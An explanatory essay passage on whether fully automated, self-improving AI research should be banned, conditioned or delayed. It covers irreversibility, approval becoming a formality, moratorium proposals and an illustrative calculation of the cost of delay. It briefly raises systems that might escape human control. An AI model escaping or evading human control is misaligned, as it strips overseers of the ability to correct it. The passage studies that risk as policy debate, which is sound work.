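Some people, including the man who left Conitzer's working group, think no conditions would make full automation acceptable. Their best argument is that the decision may be irreversible. Human approval could also become a formality, since people would have to judge one superhuman system on the advice of another. Conitzer points out that judges may already find it hard to overrule a simple program that labels a defendant high-risk.

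Others would allow it under conditions but disagree about which ones. Altman and Brockman want adequate safeguards at each limit, Amodei wants testing and waiting periods, and Conitzer wants a better understanding of the possible outcomes. In March 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked the White House for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control, including self-improving ones. Conditions that people can eventually meet are easier to defend than a permanent ban, but they offer little protection if the company that wants to proceed also decides whether it has met them.

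Part of the case against delay is that people lose benefits in the meantime. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still supports slowing down, and a rough calculation with invented numbers may help explain why. If automated research would eventually prevent a million deaths a year, a 90-day delay would lead to about 250,000 deaths that could have been prevented. But if the delay also lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in 30,000, it would save slightly more lives than that on average. A permanent ban would lead to far more deaths than a short delay, unless people could get most of the benefits another way, such as through the co-improvement that Weston and Foerster propose.

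The stronger objection to delay is that it may not reduce the risk at all. Anthropic argues that if careful labs pause alone, the least careful will set the pace. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the company supported a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations calls this an "extremely complex process of AI arms control" and doubts that the race can slow down. The Institute for Progress would rather prepare the government for automated research. It proposes at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. It also proposes speeding up defensive and commercial uses of AI.
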